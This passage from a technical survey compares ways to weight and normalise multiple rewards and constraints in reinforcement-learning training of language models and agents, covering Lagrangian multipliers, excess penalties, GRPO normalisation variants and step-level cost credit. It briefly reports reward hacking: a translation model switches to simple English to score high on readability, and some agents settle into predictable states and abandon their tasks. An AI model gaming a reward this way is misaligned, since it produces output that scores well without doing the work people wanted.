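Making success a constraint, as in the last row, solved the problem. Failure then raised the success multiplier, and the agent learned to reach the goal within the other limits. It learned even faster when the task reward, which also gives credit for moving closer to the goal, was weighted by the success multiplier whenever that was larger than the reward's own weight. The same method met four limits on a much larger map, though training took up to 50 million steps. These results are good evidence for using multipliers, but the comparison with fixed penalties is somewhat uneven because the five-constraint agents trained for 10 million steps and the fixed-penalty agents for 3 million.

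### Penalising only the excess

Multipliers can also make training oscillate. Suppose a character earns 1 for a trip through lava and 0.8 for a detour, and is allowed to cross lava on at most 1% of trips. The best policy crosses on 1% of trips. But once the penalty is subtracted from the reward, the model does best by always crossing if the multiplier is below 0.2 and never crossing if it is above 0.2. The multiplier may therefore keep moving above and below 0.2 while the model switches between always crossing and never crossing.

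Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe oscillations as a common weakness of Lagrangian training in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) object in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* that earlier guarantees for their problem hold only on average over training. Caution at one point in training can then offset excess violations at another, so these guarantees don't ensure that the final model, which is the one the user gets, satisfies the constraints.

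Both papers instead penalise the amount by which the rate exceeds its limit. If q is the share of trips through lava, a quadratic penalty gives the objective

0.8 + 0.2q − β max(0, q − 0.01)²,

which is highest at q = 0.01 + 0.1/β. The result is a stable mixture that slightly exceeds the limit, at 2% for β = 10 and 1.1% for β = 100. A penalty proportional to the excess meets the limit exactly once its weight is above 0.2. Gao and colleagues prove the general version, in which the weight must exceed the largest multiplier at the optimum. Their method uses this linear penalty near the limit and a quadratic one far from it. Wolf and colleagues use a quadratic penalty with a REINFORCE gradient and prove a guarantee for the final policy, but for agents that explore as widely as possible, not for ordinary task rewards.

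### Adding rewards before or after standardising

GRPO can change the effective size of all these weights when it standardises the rewards. If outputs violate a constraint 5% of the time, the violation indicator has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.22, so standardising it multiplies its weight by 4.6. The factor is 2 at a violation rate of 50%, 10 at 1% and 32 at 0.1%. In a group of eight outputs, it can't exceed 3.0, because the lowest rate that gives a signal is one in eight.

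The alternative is joint normalisation, which adds up the weighted rewards and then standardises the sum. To compare the two, suppose half the answers are correct and 5% violate a constraint, with correctness and violations independent. A correct answer scores 1 and a violation scores −1.

| Output | Reward | Advantage, joint | Advantage, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no violation | 1 | +1.01 | +1.23 |
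| Correct, violation | 0 | −0.83 | −3.36 |
| Wrong, no violation | 0 | −0.83 | −0.77 |
| Wrong, violation | −1 | −2.66 | −5.36 |

Joint normalisation keeps the chosen trade-off, in which one violation cancels one correct answer. Separate normalisation penalises a violation 2.3 times as heavily as a wrong answer, and this ratio changes with the violation rate. But it gives both rewards equal influence on the update, whereas under joint normalisation correctness accounts for 84% of the variance. Whether normalisation distorts the weights therefore depends on whether they were meant to set the trade-off between violations and correct answers or each reward's share of influence on the update.

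Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, argue that rewards should have equal influence. They prove that, when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the joint advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

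Their translation experiment shows what can happen when one reward dominates. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using automatic scores for accuracy and readability as separate rewards.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Judge prefers it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO, joint | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
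| Dr. GRPO, no division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| Separate | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score varied more, and with joint normalisation the model eventually stopped writing Japanese and produced simple English, which the readability checker rated 0.99 in one example. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, also made this model worse, so the main problem is the rewards' original scales. Separate normalisation is a convenient way to correct them when nobody knows how much weight one point of readability should have.

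Their other test, a choice among 50 actions with three noisy rewards, is weaker evidence. All three rewards have the same best action and differ mostly in noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Separate normalisation wins by reducing the influence of the noisiest reward rather than by balancing conflicting goals.

### When a small weight has a large effect

Joint normalisation preserves the rewards' relative weights only within a group. If every output in a group gets the same main reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller reward's weight, as it did for L1's length penalty. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested how much damage this does by training language-model agents on household tasks in a text environment, with a small extra reward based on how well they predicted the next observation. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages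 reached about the same size and the final success rate was 0% or 1%. The agents had settled into situations they could predict perfectly and stopped doing the tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level without the extra reward.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from removing the division. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and the correct format in 76.3% of outputs. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3% and no output had the correct format. Both results may be due to the division amplifying the smaller reward, which ruined Wang's agents because that reward was a distraction but helped the Qwen model learn a format it needed.

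GDPO standardises each reward separately, adds the results, and then standardises the totals over the whole batch so that extra rewards don't enlarge the update. GDPO raised accuracy to 32.8% and format compliance to 80.7%. Liu, Dong and colleagues standardise the rewards separately because joint normalisation loses information. For example, with two outputs and two binary rewards, joint normalisation gives total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages (−0.71 and +0.71) as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO gives the second pair −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch step.

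Another of the paper's examples doesn't work. Three outputs score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. The paper claims that GDPO would give one, but the standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41, which cancel exactly. With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal for any two binary goals that always conflict.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

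Changing the weights did surprisingly little in GDPO's mathematics experiments. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model got one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over. The model learned the easy goal first whatever its weight, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed it. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On the 2024 AIME, the results were:

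| Length reward | Normalisation | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | Joint | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | Joint | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy by 3.1 points with joint normalisation and 4.6 with separate normalisation, but also led to more long answers. Separate normalisation raised accuracy by 2.9 points without the condition and 4.4 with it, so the two changes improved accuracy by about the same amount.

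Other researchers are less convinced by GDPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, lists four variants that normalised rewards separately, none of which beat a single reward that depended on correctness. The evidence is thin, since one variant crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory after about 213 steps. But the collection's advice to make secondary rewards conditional on correctness is consistent with GDPO's own best result.

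*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, points out that an output can violate a safety rule and still get a positive total advantage. Normalising each reward separately makes this more likely when violations are common. If half the group violates the rule, each violation contributes only −1, and two other rewards at +1 each outweigh it. A constraint that must never be outweighed needs a condition on the other rewards as well as a weight.

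*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, found that strict length limits left few successful outputs per group. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then made training unstable, so *TRiMS* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps one unusual group from dominating.

### Multipliers inside GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines the limits and softmax weights from the game experiments, on which Girgis also worked, with a comparison of joint and separate normalisation. It shows that with joint normalisation, a standardised cost has an effective weight of λₖσₖ/σ, where σₖ is the cost's standard deviation and σ is that of the combined reward. Changing one multiplier changes σ and so rescales every other term.

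In the first experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid with lava and a draining battery, with a 1% violation rate allowed for each constraint. Joint normalisation pushed both rates close to zero early on, even though the multipliers were small, and the agent learned less reliably. With fixed weights, even a lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits. Separate normalisation let both rates rise towards 1%, which gave the agent more freedom to reach the goal.

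A driving benchmark showed the opposite error. A three-billion-parameter model planned routes with limits of 1% each on collisions it caused, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The table compares the results on real scenes, and its last column gives the overall score on harder synthetic scenes.

| Training | Stays in drivable area | Progress | Overall score | Overall, synthetic |
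|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, joint | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Multipliers, joint | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, separate | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Equal fixed weights made the model drive further but worse than before. With multipliers and joint normalisation, the drivable-area constraint received nearly all the weight, but progress kept improving and the violation rate stayed too high. The cancellation that Wang describes would explain both these results and the grid results. In a group where no route leaves the drivable area, only progress varies, and normalisation restores it to full strength however small its weight. The same happens to the lava penalty in a grid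 group where every attempt reaches the goal.

A multiplier can compensate for a constant factor such as 4.6, because it keeps adjusting until the rate meets the limit, but not for a factor that differs from group to group. This is a better argument for separate normalisation than faithfulness to the Lagrangian, whose multipliers are set in the original units. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the Lagrangian objective exactly.

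Even the best version left the drivable area in 7.2% of real scenes, seven times the limit, and in 17% of synthetic ones. PPO with multipliers, which needs a critic, had fewer collisions and the best score on synthetic scenes.

On grade-school mathematics, they treated correctness and two format rules as constraints and rewarded short answers. Accuracy on the test problems was:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
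|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Multipliers, joint | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Multipliers, separate | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

GDPO also normalises separately, so the multipliers probably explain most of the gap between it and the last row. At seven billion parameters, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens and those in the last row 257, which suggests that GDPO gave up accuracy for brevity. Different GDPO weights, or a length reward only for correct answers, might have closed some of the gap. The limits also didn't hold on new problems. The largest models reached the required 95% accuracy in training but only 73% to 89% on the test, depending on the method.

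Practitioners still have to choose limits that the model can reach. Girgis and colleagues set the accuracy requirement at 75%, 90% or 95% depending on model size, and warn that one infeasible limit can stall progress on all the others.

### Which step caused the violation

Even with better weights, an answer that breaks a tone rule in its second sentence and a length limit at the end still gets one score for the whole output. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns to divide such a judgement among the steps. Its training data are sequences of states and actions, labelled by whether the agent has violated an unknown constraint so far.

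A recurrent network reads the sequence and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that no violation has occurred, and training fits this product to the labels. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. For a sequence of four steps:

| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
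| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

Step 3 gets 95% of the total cost, even though the label covered the whole sequence. A Lagrangian method can then limit the average total cost. To make at least 90% of sequences acceptable, Low and colleagues set the limit at −log 0.9 = 0.105. This limit is stricter than necessary. If 95% of sequences have a predicted probability of 1 of being acceptable and the rest have 0.01, the average probability is 95%, but the average cost is 0.23, which exceeds the limit.

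TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without exceeding a hidden cost limit. On the eight tasks in the main comparison, its average costs were between 11.3 and 24.1, below the limit of 25. A simpler method that also wasn't given the costs or the limit stayed below it on only three of the eight and used more labels than TraCeS, for example 12,000 instead of 4,005 on one task. Standard PPO with multipliers had access to the true costs and still exceeded the limit on three tasks. The safety of TraCeS sometimes reduced performance, and its reward on a running task was 21% lower than PPO's. The learned costs tended to peak near the step where the true total crossed the limit.

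Some of this should carry over to text, but the experiments don't test it. TraCeS assumes that a violation can't be undone. That holds for a banned word or a maximum length, but not for a missing keyword or an open bracket, which later tokens can fix. For many violations that can't be undone, a program can find the offending token exactly, so credit doesn't need to be learned. Learned credit would be most useful for constraints that need judgement, such as tone, where labels are expensive. Low and colleagues tried human labels on one running task, with 100 labelled sequences per run, and TraCeS violated the constraint less often than two rival methods. But the labeller only had to judge whether a simulated robot fell over. The error behind a contradiction in an essay is harder to locate, because the sentence that completes the contradiction may be the correct one.

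Several constraints would also need separate labels and probably separate estimators, since one accept-or-reject label doesn't show which rule the output broke. Per-step penalties can make the normalisation problem worse. In Wang's text environment, the software standardised the rewards of all steps in a group together, up to 200 values instead of four. This raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 to about 14, so a small penalty on a single step can outweigh everything else in the update.
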